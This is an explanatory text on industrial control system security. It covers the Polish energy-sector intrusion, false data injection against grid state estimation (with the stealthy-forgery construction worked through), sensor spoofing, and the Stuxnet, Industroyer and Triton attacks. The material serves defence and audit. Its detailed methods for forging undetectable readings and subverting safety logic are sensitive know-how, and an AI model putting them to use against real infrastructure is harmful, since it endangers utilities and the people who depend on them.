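The grid operator required wind farms to use a serial protocol for all communication with the RTU, which makes it harder for someone who has taken over a substation to attack the operator's network directly. The wind farm complied, and an inspector who checked the site against the operator's requirements would have passed it. But the rule didn't cover the page on which technicians change the router's settings. The router had a serial connection to the RTU and also an Ethernet connection to the farm's ordinary network, where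 the attackers already were, so they could reach the settings without using the serial link.

The installer had changed the router's default password. CERT Polska could not determine how the attackers obtained the new password, or whether they exploited a flaw in the router instead. A protection that is present, switched on and correctly set can still fail, so tracing the paths is a separate step in the audit.

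The second gap was in the private mobile network, which was meant to connect each site to the grid operator but also let any device contact any other. In such a network with 200 sites, the operator needs 200 connections, one to each site. Letting the sites contact each other adds 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible connections that serve no purpose. Mobile networks can block this traffic with a setting called client isolation. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that organisations with similar networks in Poland commonly left this traffic unblocked, and that, to the team's knowledge, the same configuration is widely used abroad.

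The attackers tried twice, three days apart, to log in to the plant's own firewall from inside the plant's network, and failed both times. By then they had little need for that access, because they had already entered the network behind the firewall through the PLC.

On an audit drawing, the route runs from the Internet through the wind farm's network and the private mobile network to the plant's control network. The farm's firewall, the mobile router and the PLC with the modem connect these networks. Securing any one of the three devices would have cut this route, but only the PLC was on the plant's premises.

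### The audit table

The table sets out what an audit of these sites could have recorded before the attacks.

| Assumption | Reality | Consequence | Check that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only authorised staff can log in remotely | A password alone was enough | A stolen password could open a whole site | Try to log in from outside with only a password |
| Each device has its own password | Many devices kept the default | Attackers erased, reset or disabled them | Try the default password from the manual on every device |
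| RTUs accept only genuine firmware | The check was missing or switched off | RTUs restarted endlessly and communication stopped | Read the version and the setting, then offer a spare RTU an altered file |
| Network segments contain an intruder | One firewall controlled access to them all | Its administrator could reach every segment | List everything a firewall administrator can reach |
| Remote users must log in again at the jump host | The VPN page stored that login for some users | One password opened both | Log in as an ordinary remote user and count the passwords |
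| A serial link separates the wind farm from the operator's network | The router also had an Ethernet connection | Attackers entered the private mobile network | Follow every cable and antenna on the router |
| The mobile network connects sites only to the operator | Any device could contact any other | Attackers reached the plant from a wind farm | With the operator's consent, try to reach one site from another |
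| Outsiders must pass the plant's firewall | A PLC with a modem sat behind it | Attackers bypassed the firewall | List every modem and SIM card, including other companies' |
| A stop during maintenance is the contractor's mistake | Attackers were in the network | Staff began repairs while the attackers were still active | Look for unexpected connections in the network logs before starting repairs |

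Most of these checks need no special tools. A technician with the manuals and permission to log in could do several at one site in a day. Checking the mobile network takes longer because the grid operator and the mobile company have to cooperate.

This kind of check can also find problems when there has been no attack. CISA and the US Coast Guard searched the network of a US critical infrastructure facility for intruders and found none, but they did identify several security risks. Their advice included not storing passwords in plain text and not sharing local administrator accounts.

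### Damage and attribution

Customers kept their heat and electricity. At the smaller plant, staff reset the PLCs and reloaded the control programs from backups, so the outage was short. The attacks are good evidence that outsiders could reach and disable this equipment, but they don't establish that the same access could have caused a blackout.

Officials have disagreed about how close the attack came to causing a blackout. The Polish prime minister said the system was never at risk, according to *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* by Dragos, an industrial security company that worked on the response. A senior minister said it came "very close" to a blackout, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* puts the number of people who could have lost electricity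 at 500,000, without explaining the figure. CERT Polska gives a similar number, but for customers who receive heat from the large plant. It also found that the grid could have withstood losing all 30 wind and solar sites. This is the most specific of these claims, and it is hard to reconcile with a near-blackout caused by those sites alone.

Investigators also disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. ESET attributed the wiper, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, a different group commonly linked to Russian military intelligence. Dragos named, with moderate confidence, a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm.

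In July 2026 the UK and the EU formally blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* accuses it of sabotage against Polish infrastructure, including heat and power plants. The month before, Russia's president had called European allegations of sabotage and cyberattacks baseless.

ESET's view may be compatible with the official one, because ESET attributed only the wiper to Sandworm and allowed that another group could have carried out the earlier steps. *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*, a June 2026 article on the Polish news site Interaktywnie, reports that ESET repeated this attribution in its review of the six months to March 2026. Which group was responsible matters little to the owner of a wind farm, because any of them could get in with a default password.

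### Why the gaps persist

One reason is that OT equipment stays in use for so long. A device may outlive its manufacturer's support, and its settings may date from a time when nobody expected an attack. Attackers take advantage of this. *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), an advisory from the US National Security Agency and its partners, reports that Centre 16 has exploited a flaw catalogued in 2008 that affects only devices past the end of their support.

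Installers also have good commercial reasons to make every site the same. If a company builds 40 solar farms, identical settings and passwords save it time on each one and let any of its technicians repair any site. Dragos says that standard configurations also let attackers repeat an attack from site to site, and that small energy sites often have tight budgets and fall below the size at which security regulations apply. Dragos has an interest in saying this because it sells security to the industry, but the CERT Polska findings support the point about repetition. At the smaller heat and power plant, one username the attackers tried on the firewall was associated with a company that installs remote control systems at renewable energy sites. They seem to have expected that the installer had left the same account there.

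Modems are easy to overlook. The attackers got into the plant through a PLC, and an inventory could correctly list it as a PLC without mentioning its mobile connection. An auditor can look for antennas and ask the accounts department which SIM cards the plant pays for. The auditor can also ask the grid operator and suppliers which ones they have provided, because a SIM card that somebody else pays for won't appear on the plant's bills.

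The hardest problem is that nobody is responsible for the whole path. The route to the turbine ran through a wind farm, a mobile network managed by the grid operator, and a heating plant. Outside contractors had set up some of the equipment. The grid operator's rule about serial links helped protect the grid operator, but it did not protect a heating plant from an attack through a wind farm. The owners of the two sites may not have known that their equipment could communicate.

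CERT Polska recommends that a plant trust a private mobile network no more than the Internet if it can't inspect or control that network. In practice, the plant puts a firewall between its control network and the device with the modem, allows only the few connections the grid operator needs, and watches for any others. It can do this alone, without settling who is responsible, even if the mobile network stays open and every wind farm on it keeps its default passwords.

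An audit also goes out of date, because protections can fail without anyone at the plant changing anything. In June 2026, CISA (2026) warned of leaked login details for about 74,000 devices made by Fortinet, which also made the firewalls at the Polish wind and solar sites. A password that was secret at the last audit may have been in that leak. Remote logins therefore need a second factor, and each line of the audit table needs a named person and a date for the next check. For example, the operator on duty at the water works on the first Monday in March could lift the float switch by hand and record whether the pump stopped.

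## Attacks on what the system measures

Closing the unwanted paths into a control network doesn't stop false readings from arriving over a permitted one. At the water works, anyone who can alter the tower's level message can make the PLC act on a false level, because it has no second gauge to check against. A power grid has hundreds of meters whose readings are related by the laws of electricity, so the control centre can check them against each other. This check is good at finding broken meters, but an attacker who knows how it works can forge several readings that agree.

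### How a grid checks its meters

Grid operators use state estimation to work out how power is flowing, including in places without a meter. The state consists mainly of the voltage angle at each bus, a junction where lines, generators or customers connect. Voltage in an alternating-current grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and the angle at a bus is how far its cycle runs ahead of or behind that of a reference bus. Power flows towards the bus that lags.

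In a linear approximation that engineers call the DC model, the meter readings depend on the angles like this:

- z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x the list of n unknown angles, and e the meter errors. H is a table of numbers that depends on how the lines connect and on each line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. There are more readings than unknowns, and because of the errors no set of angles fits them all exactly. The software therefore computes the least-squares estimate x̂, using a matrix W that gives accurate meters more weight:

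- x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the meter readings and the values the estimate predicts for them. The software divides each meter's residual by the meter's typical error, squares the results and adds them up. If the total passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm. Engineers set the threshold so that ordinary noise causes false alarms at a chosen rate, such as 5 percent.

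Suppose three buses are joined in a triangle by lines of reactance 1, so the flow on each line equals the difference between the angles at its ends. Bus 1 has a generator, bus 3 has customers, and bus 2 is only a junction. The true flows are f12 = 0.10, f13 = 0.20 and f23 = 0.10, where 1 might stand for 100 megawatts. The angle difference between buses 1 and 3 is the same by either route, so f13 = f12 + f23.

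Suppose an attacker raises the reading of f13 alone by 0.05. The three readings no longer add up, and the best fit spreads the mismatch equally over them. If the attacker raises f23 by 0.05 as well, they add up again.

| Line | True flow | One forged reading | Best fit | Two forged readings | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.117 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| f13 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.233 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
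| f23 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.117 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Length of residual | | | 0.029 | | 0 |

Forging one reading by 0.05 leaves a residual of 0.05/3 at each of the three meters, so the length of the residual vector is 0.05/√3, or about 0.029. If a meter's typical error is 0.01, the total is 8.3, above the 5 percent threshold of 3.84. The alarm sounds, but operators can't tell which reading is wrong because all three residuals are the same size. Changing a single reading by 0.03 would give a total of 3.0, which is below the threshold and could pass as noise.

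With two readings forged, no alarm goes off. The operators now see customers at bus 3 drawing 0.40, a third more than the 0.30 they really use.

### Why the forgery leaves no trace

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in any grid the linear model describes. The attacker chooses an error c to put into the estimated angles and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate and the new residual are:

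- (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c
- (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

In the first line, the matrices in front of Hc cancel H, so the estimate moves by exactly c. In the second, Hc cancels, so the attack doesn't change the residual. A stricter threshold would therefore cause more false alarms without catching the forgery. In the triangle, c lowers the angle at bus 3 by 0.05, and Hc adds 0, 0.05 and 0.05 to the three readings.

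Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) find in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* that, in the linear model with meters only on the lines, the check tests only whether the flows add up around each loop of the grid. It therefore does not check a line that belongs to no loop, such as the single line to a remote town.

False readings can lead to physical damage because operators and software use the estimate to decide how much each generator should produce. Suppose the line from bus 1 to bus 3 can safely carry 0.22, and the attacker lowers f13 and f23 by 0.05 each. Operators see a flow of 0.15 and spare capacity of 0.07, but the true flow is 0.20 and only 0.02 is left. If they schedule more power over the line, they can overload it while the display shows it within its limit. In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) simulated attacks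 of this kind with a nonlinear grid model and found that moderate shifts in the apparent load could overload lines.

### What the attacker has to know and control

The attacker has to know H, which means knowing the grid's layout and line properties, and has to alter the right readings before they reach the estimator. In a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that altering the readings from ten meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one angle.

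Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tried the attack on real control-centre software running a simulated grid of 14 substations. Their target was the reading for a line between two substations. When they altered only that reading, the software missed changes of up to 20 megawatts but detected changes above 30 and discarded the reading. When they altered seven readings from five substations together, no bad-data alarm went off even with the target wrong by 150 megawatts, more than half the line's nominal 260. At 200 megawatts the software's estimator failed to reach a solution, which operators would notice.

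The false estimate did trigger more warnings from another part of the software, which checks for problems that an equipment outage could cause. It gave 2 warnings before the attack and 27 at 150 megawatts. The warnings could lead an operator to respond to a problem that doesn't exist.

### Doubts about whether anyone would do it

Liu, Ning and Reiter, who discovered the attack, also raised some of the best objections. In a longer paper with the same title (2011), they note that the grid's configuration changes often because of daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only the control centre knows its current state. Many meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong even without an alarm.

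In the triangle, maintenance can expose a forgery. Suppose the line between buses 1 and 3 consists of two parallel circuits and a crew takes one out of service, which doubles the line's reactance. The loop condition becomes 2 × f13 = f12 + f23. An attacker who doesn't know this and still adds 0.05 to f13 and f23 leaves a residual of about 0.020 and a total of 4.2, just enough to trigger the alarm. But Teixeira and colleagues show that changes elsewhere in the grid need not matter, so the attacker needs up-to-date information only about the part under attack.

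Another objection is that real grids are not linear. In *Designing False Data Injection Attacks Penetrating AC-based Bad Data Detection System*, Tran, Pota and colleagues (2020) built 100 attacks from a linear model and tested them on a commercial nonlinear estimator with a nine-bus grid. None succeeded. The estimator found no solution in 46 cases, and the other 54 attacks failed to pass the bad data check.

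Teixeira and colleagues had also used a linear model against a nonlinear estimator, so the two results seem to conflict. The choice of c probably explains the difference. Tran and colleagues chose it at random, which would usually disturb angles all over the grid, while Teixeira and colleagues looked for the smallest set of changes that would shift one flow. A nonlinear estimator is therefore more likely to detect a random attack than a carefully chosen one. Tran and colleagues then designed an attack using the nonlinear equations, and it passed the same commercial check. The attacker would need to read the state of part of the grid and overwrite its readings, for instance through an operator's account.

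Researchers have recently tried to design attacks that don't require prior knowledge of the grid. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (Reda, Anwar and Mahmood, 2021) calls an attack "blind" if it infers the necessary relationships from recorded measurements. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained a neural network on past readings and built the general form of the power equations into it. In simulations of six grids with 14 to 200 buses, the network's forged readings passed the residual test at least as often as genuine readings are meant to. Li and colleagues found that recovering every possible stealthy attack on a nonlinear grid from readings alone is practically impossible, but an attacker needs only one that works.

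Most such attacks still require more access than an attacker is likely to have. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, consider it impractical to assume that every bus has meters and that an attacker can alter them all. They simulated an attacker who controls 10, 30, 60 or 100 percent of the sensors in a 300-bus grid. On average, the forged data passed one standard residual test 83 percent of the time and another 86 percent of the time. Readings from meters the attacker doesn't control can reveal the forgery.

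An attack that passes a single test 83 percent of the time is less likely to pass repeated tests. Tran and colleagues say estimators generally run every 5 to 10 minutes, so an hour-long attack faces 6 to 12 tests. If the results were independent, the attack would have an 11 to 34 percent chance of passing them all, though the real chance may be higher.

Forgeries made by neural networks can also give themselves away by containing too little noise. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) points out that a network trained to reproduce measurements learns their regular pattern but can't predict each meter's random error, so its readings agree with each other more closely than real ones do. Against three such attacks, a test that also raises an alarm when the residual is too small had a detection rate of up to 99 percent,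 compared with at most 5 percent for the ordinary test. The change is cheap because it needs no new equipment. However, it doesn't catch an attacker who adds Hc to live readings, because those readings still contain real noise, and the paper doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the new test.

The most serious doubt is whether an attacker would have a reason to forge measurements. Teixeira and colleagues concede that an attacker with detailed knowledge of the grid and access to several RTUs could most likely do something more destructive. The attackers in Poland, for example, erased or disabled the RTUs they controlled. No grid incident is publicly known to have used false data injection against state estimation. This doesn't prove that nobody has tried, because a successful forgery sets off no alarm.

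The attack gives designers a reason not to treat the absence of a bad-data alarm as proof that the readings are true, but less reason to spend money on the estimator before fixing default passwords.

### Deceiving the sensor itself

An attacker can also change what the sensor detects without altering any messages. Encrypting the messages doesn't help, because the reading is already false when the device sends it. Bulusu lists false satellite-navigation signals and sound aimed at gyroscopes among the attacks that bypass ordinary computer security in this way.

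A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position and the time from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and the format of the civilian ones is public. A nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A jammed receiver usually reports that it has lost the signal, but a spoofed one can keep giving a position and time that look normal.

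Power grids depend on these signals mainly for time. Phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, need synchronized clocks across the whole grid and usually get the time from satellites. In a 50-hertz grid, an angle of 0.05 radians corresponds to 159 millionths of a second. An attacker who shifts the clock at bus 3 by that much causes the same error in its measured angle as in the triangle example, without breaking into any computer. The flow meter readings would still be inconsistent with the false angle, so the attack works best where operators rely on the measured angles alone.

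Aviation has the best figures on interference. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the airline association IATA reported in June 2025 that cases of aircraft losing the satellite signal rose 220 percent between 2021 and 2024. This shows that interference is growing, but the figure excludes false signals, so it doesn't show how much of the interference is spoofing.

A good local clock limits the damage. If it drifts by no more than one microsecond a day, the device can reject a satellite time that jumps by 159 microseconds. An attacker who shifts the time by no more than the clock's drift would need about five months to build up the same error. Europe's Galileo satellites also send data that lets a receiver confirm where a navigation message came from, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them slightly late.

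Attackers can use sound to disrupt a drone's gyroscope, a chip with a tiny vibrating structure whose movement changes when the drone turns. Sound at the structure's resonant frequency also changes its movement, so the chip registers a rotation that isn't happening. The flight controller then corrects for the false rotation, which can make the drone unstable.

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son and colleagues (2015) tested 15 kinds of gyroscope with an ordinary loudspeaker and found resonant frequencies in seven. They then used sound to attack two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes. One crashed in all 20 trials, while the other stayed in the air. Sound weakens quickly with distance, so attacking a flying drone from the ground is much harder.

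Fitting two identical gyroscopes is a poor defence because the same tone can disturb both. Sound-absorbing material helps, as does a second sensor that works on a different principle. Likewise, at the water works, a float switch can reveal a false reading from a pressure gauge because the switch doesn't measure pressure.

### Defences and their limits

Defenders can make stealthy forgery impossible in the linear model by protecting a set of meters whose readings determine all the angles, using guarded equipment and authenticated messages. Any error c then changes at least one protected reading, which the attacker can't alter. The triangle has two unknown angles, so it needs two protected meters. Protecting only f12 wouldn't stop the attack in the example, which doesn't change that reading. The 300-bus grid has 299 unknown angles, so it needs at least 299 of its 1,122 meters protected.

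The operators can get some protection without adding meters. Bus 2 has no generator and no customers, so the power entering it must equal the power leaving it. If the operators give the estimator this fact as if it were a perfect reading, an attacker who wants to deceive them about bus 3 has to forge all three line readings instead of two.

Partial protection makes attacks harder without ruling them out. Teixeira and colleagues calculated how many readings an attacker would have to change to forge any given one without triggering an alarm. About a third of the readings required three or four changes, and another third required six to ten. Some others required more than 20 or were impossible to forge. Adding every possible meter raised many of these numbers, but an attacker could still forge every reading that was forgeable before. Authentication shows which device sent a reading, so it can't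 detect an intruder who controls that device or a false signal fed to the sensor.

*Secure Control against Replay Attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) proposed a defence against an attacker who plays back old readings, as the Stuxnet malware did to hide its sabotage. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. Replayed readings can then be detected because they show the effect of an earlier signal instead of the current one.

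The water works could do this by pausing the pump for ten minutes at secret times. During each pause the tower receives 21 cubic metres less than it otherwise would, so the level should be 4.2 percentage points lower. If the readings don't show this dip, they may be a recording. The pauses add wear to the pump and make the tower fill more slowly. In general, a stronger test signal is easier to detect but disturbs the process more.

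The signal doesn't expose every forgery. An attacker who adds 20 points to each live reading leaves the dip in place. An attacker who can read the commands and has a good model of the tower can calculate the right dip and forge it. The method also needs a command to vary, and state estimation has none because it only observes the grid.

Secure estimation tries to recover a system's true state even when some sensors give false readings. In *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014) showed that if an attacker may corrupt any q sensors, an estimator can always recover the state only if the system stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed. A system is observable if its sensor readings are enough to determine its state. The number is 2q because two different states might each match all but q of the readings. The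 two states would then agree on every sensor outside those 2q, so the estimator can't distinguish them unless the remaining sensors rule out such a match. No estimator can guarantee recovery when half or more of the sensors are false.

The triangle with three flow meters fails this condition even for one false sensor, because a single remaining meter can't determine two angles, so the operators could see that a reading was wrong but not which one. Suppose they add a meter at each bus to measure the net power entering or leaving there. Any two of the six meters now determine both angles, so the grid stays observable after the removal of any four, and the estimator can tolerate two forged readings. If an attacker raises f13 and f23 as before, the true state still matches the other four readings, while the false state matches only three of the six.

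Finding the right state can be slow, because a simple method has to try every combination of suspect meters. With 1,122 meters, there are about 8 × 10²³ ways to choose ten. Faster methods exist, but they sometimes miss an answer that the exhaustive search would find. Meter noise also makes small forgeries hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

A worse problem is that the condition counts individual sensors, but an attacker who breaks into one device can forge the readings of several. According to Teixeira and colleagues, a single RTU usually collects all the measurements in a substation. Suppose the RTU at bus 3 reports f13, f23 and the power leaving bus 3, and an attacker forges all three to fit the false state. The reading of f12 also fits, because this attack doesn't change f12. Four readings then support the false state and three support the true one, so the estimator accepts the forged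 readings and rejects the genuine power readings from buses 1 and 2.

Designers should therefore apply the condition to RTUs, or to logins if several RTUs share one. In the triangle, they could measure each line at both ends, so that every RTU reports the flows on both of its lines. Both angles can then be calculated from any one RTU's readings, and a forged RTU can be identified because the other two agree. This doesn't work for a bus at the end of a single line, because only its own RTU and its neighbour's measure anything that depends on its angle.

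## Attacks on control logic and safety systems

An attacker who can reprogram the PLC does not need to forge readings. In the control loop's third equation, u = π(x̂, r), a false tower reading changes x̂, the estimated volume, but leaves the controller's program intact. Reprogramming the PLC replaces π, the rule that turns the estimate into a command, so the pump can do the wrong thing even when the gauge and the estimate are both right.

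Engineers program PLCs with the manufacturer's software, which copies the program and its settings out of the PLC as a project file, lets the engineer edit them and loads them back. Suppose an intruder at the water works uses this software to add two rules that keep the pump running when the tower is more than 90 percent full and, from then on, report 89 percent to the operator's display. The PLC switches this pump on about a thousand times a year, so the command looks familiar to anyone monitoring the network. On an ordinary afternoon, the last 50 cubic metres fill in 42 minutes, and the tower then overflows unless the float switch cuts the pump's power.

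An attack like this may involve neither malware nor a programming error. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, an analysis of the Stuxnet malware, Langner (2013) writes that in industrial control "the worst vulnerabilities are not bugs, they are features". A manufacturer can patch a bug but can't remove the ability to reprogram a PLC, because engineers need it.

### Stuxnet's two attacks

Stuxnet, which a Belarusian antivirus company found in 2010, targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant spun uranium gas at high speed in centrifuges linked in cascades of 164. The centrifuges often broke, so Iran built a protection system that let a cascade keep running without the broken ones. When a centrifuge vibrated, valves isolated it from the others. Isolating several in the same part of the cascade raised the gas pressure in the rest, and an exhaust valve then released the excess.

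An early version of Stuxnet, which someone submitted to an online malware scanner in 2007, attacked this protection system. According to Langner, it worked like this:

1. Malicious code in the PLC placed itself between the legitimate program and the sensors and valves.
2. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the legitimate program, the software alarms and the operators' screens all received normal values.
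3. It closed valves at both ends of the cascade. Gas kept flowing in but couldn't leave, so the pressure rose.
4. It kept the exhaust valves shut, probably by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure counted as normal.

The legitimate program ran throughout, but its commands no longer reached the valves. A 21-second loop of recorded sensor readings repeats about 171 times an hour. Real sensor noise doesn't repeat exactly, so a separate computer could have looked for the repetition, although attackers who expected that could have added fresh noise.

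In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method, changing the speed of the centrifuges. Langner found that only the pressure attack replayed recorded readings to hide its effects, although many accounts say the speed attack did so too. During the speed attack, the malicious code suspended the legitimate program that normally updated the speed stored in the PLC's memory, so a display reading from that memory would have kept showing the last value from before the attack. Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so nobody would have found an unchanging number odd.

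Stuxnet raised the centrifuges' speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. This increased the stress in the spinning tubes by about 80 percent, because stress grows with the square of speed. The next time, the code slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop and then sped them up again, passing through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. According to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis of the code by the security company Symantec, Stuxnet waited about 13 days before the first change and about 27 days before each later one. Engineers would have had trouble connecting breakages so far apart with a single cause.

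The protection system still worked during the speed attack and could isolate a centrifuge that began to break. But it didn't control the speed, so it could only limit the consequences. The attackers chose to leave it alone, and Langner takes this as a sign that they wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually rather than destroy them all at once.

How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, found in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that more centrifuges broke than expected and that Stuxnet could have been the cause. Langner points out that outsiders don't know how many PLCs Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. The evidence of what the attackers intended is better because the code survives. Symantec found only an unfinished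 copy of the pressure attack in the versions it studied, but *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, later described an earlier version that closed valves at Natanz.

### The Kyiv substation

On 17 December 2016, malware opened circuit breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off power to part of the city for about an hour. ESET, which analysed the malware, named it Industroyer, and Dragos named it CrashOverride. The malware used the same protocols as a control centre and sent the breakers ordinary "open" commands. It could repeat these commands in a loop, reopening a breaker after an operator closed it. Unlike in the Stuxnet attack, the attackers didn't have to reprogram anything in the substation.

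The malware also erased files on the control computers, so operators could not see or command the substation from their screens. Staff switched to manual control and restored the power.

Another part of the malware targeted protective relays, which have to open a breaker within a fraction of a second when the current becomes dangerous. It was designed to exploit a known flaw that would make one manufacturer's relays stop responding until someone restarted them. The attempt failed because the attackers wrote the relays' network addresses incorrectly.

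In 2019 Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, argued that the attackers had intended the blackout only as a step towards physical damage. He reconstructed their plan from the order of events. The malware would open the breakers, blind the operators and disable the relays. The operators would then hurry to close the breakers by hand, unaware that the relays were off. If the returning current was too high, nothing would interrupt it, and it could damage equipment that takes months to replace.

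The timing supports Slowik's argument. A relay isn't needed on a line without power, so disabling it after the breakers open makes little difference until someone restores the power. But the attackers may have disabled whatever they could just to slow the recovery. Damage would also have required an excessive current during the restoration and no working backup relay. Slowik's account is plausible, but it depends on a tool that failed, and nobody has publicly reported damaged transmission equipment. Either way, operators should check that the relays respond before restoring power after an attack.

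### Triton

In 2017, attackers reached the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. Each controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on the result, so that one faulty processor can't cause or prevent a shutdown. The attackers took over a computer that engineers used to program the controllers. From there, their malware, Triton, used the manufacturer's programming protocol to add code to the controllers' memory.

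The attack was discovered because the safety system tripped. FireEye, a security company that worked on the response, reported that the controllers shut the process down after the three processors failed a check that compares their program code. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, this happened twice. The plant assumed that an ordinary fault had caused the first shutdown, in June 2017, and restarted. It called in outside investigators only after the second, in August. The Polish heat and power plant made a similar assumption when its turbine stopped during maintenance.

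US prosecutors say the attackers designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. Disabling a safety system doesn't cause an accident unless something else goes wrong in the plant. The attackers might have planned to cause that second failure themselves, or to wait for one. If their code had worked, the plant could have run for months without protection, and the operators would have had no reason to suspect it.

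The processors disagreed partly by luck. Voting helps against random hardware faults, but if attackers load the same working malicious program into all three processors, all three will give the same wrong answer.

### Attacks on US water and energy sites

The Saudi plant had separate safety controllers, but at many smaller sites the logic that stops a pump or raises an alarm runs in the same PLC as the ordinary controls. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI and other US agencies (AA26-097A), describes attacks on such logic. The victims included waterworks, energy companies and local governments. Their PLCs were reachable from the Internet, and the attackers connected to them from rented servers, using the manufacturers' programming software.

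In April 2026, the FBI and its partners reported that the attackers had copied project files and falsified values on operators' displays. Their 22 July update reported that the attackers had also changed control logic. At one victim, the attackers loaded a project file that kept the normal control logic but added code to override the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies also found that the attackers had disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without operators knowing. They don't say how many victims this affected. A few organisations suffered disruption and financial loss.

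An attacker has good reason to keep the normal logic. If the pump still starts at 40 percent and the doser still follows the flow, nobody has cause to inspect the program. Deleting the program stops the plant, which brings an engineer to the site the same day.

Copying the project file first also helps the attacker, because the file contains the control rules and limits, which are much of what an intruder usually doesn't know about the plant. Langner expected attackers to use a plant's safety studies in the same way, since these explain what can go wrong and which protection prevents it. Owners should therefore protect both as carefully as passwords.

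The July update warns in particular about reusable modules, blocks of code that a program calls from several places. Suppose the water works uses one module to check every limit, including tower level, pump pressure and chlorine dose. An intruder who changes that module can disable all those checks at once, and an engineer who reads only the main program won't see the change.

### How the campaign spread

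The advisory says the 2026 attacks resemble a campaign that began in November 2023, in which CyberAv3ngers, a group that is part of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, compromised at least 75 devices. The earlier attacks are best known for the political messages they left on screens, but the FBI reported that the group had also written its own ladder logic, a kind of PLC program that looks like a wiring diagram. According to the July update, investigators still find this malicious code in devices.

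*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (Unit 42, 30 November 2026) attributes the recent activity to the same group and describes targets in the UK as well as the US. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the group moved from tools for one manufacturer's equipment to tools for several between February 2025 and August 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). The advisory shows a similar broadening in the equipment attacked. In April the agencies had confirmed attacks only on PLCs from Rockwell Automation, but by July they had added equipment from Schneider Electric and Siemens.

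IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports Unit 42's further finding that the group used more than 65 rented servers. From March to June 2026, the group also added software for another family of industrial products to one of its workstations about once a month. On one day in November 2025, nine servers sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations. If they divided the work evenly, each server sent each organisation only about 31 probes, few enough to stay below the threshold of many network-scanning alarms. Unit 42 thinks the group probably connected with standard engineering software, so its traffic could look like an engineer's.

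Unit 42 provides new evidence about the servers, but it cites the US authorities for its statement that the attackers rewrote safety logic, so that statement isn't a second confirmation. News reports can make the campaign sound more like Triton than it was. Geller (2026) writes in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* that the group now sabotages computers used for safety processes. The advisory describes changes to safety logic in PLC project files and doesn't report an attack on a separate safety controller.

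Other attackers may be responsible for some incidents that resemble this campaign. The July 2026 attacks that locked US water works out of their PLCs had clear technical similarities to it, but LevelBlue (2026), a security company, noted that as of 3 August the authorities had not publicly attributed the Minnesota incidents to anyone.

The Hacker News also links the group to attacks on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026. The attackers tampered with temperature settings and forced units to heat and defrost continuously, apparently to spoil the food. These refrigerators have to defrost periodically, so the defrost command was legitimate and did harm only because it ran continuously.

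### What the protections had in common

| Attack | What the attackers altered | What operators saw | Protection that should have prevented harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, pressure | PLC program, valves and probably sensor calibration | Recorded normal readings | Exhaust valves and software alarms | Damage unclear |
| Stuxnet, speed | PLC program and motor speed | Last normal speed, if a display showed it | Cascade protection, which still worked but didn't control speed | Possibly many broken centrifuges |
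| Kyiv | Breaker positions, through valid commands | Open breakers, then failed computers | Protective relays, which the attackers failed to disable | About an hour without power |
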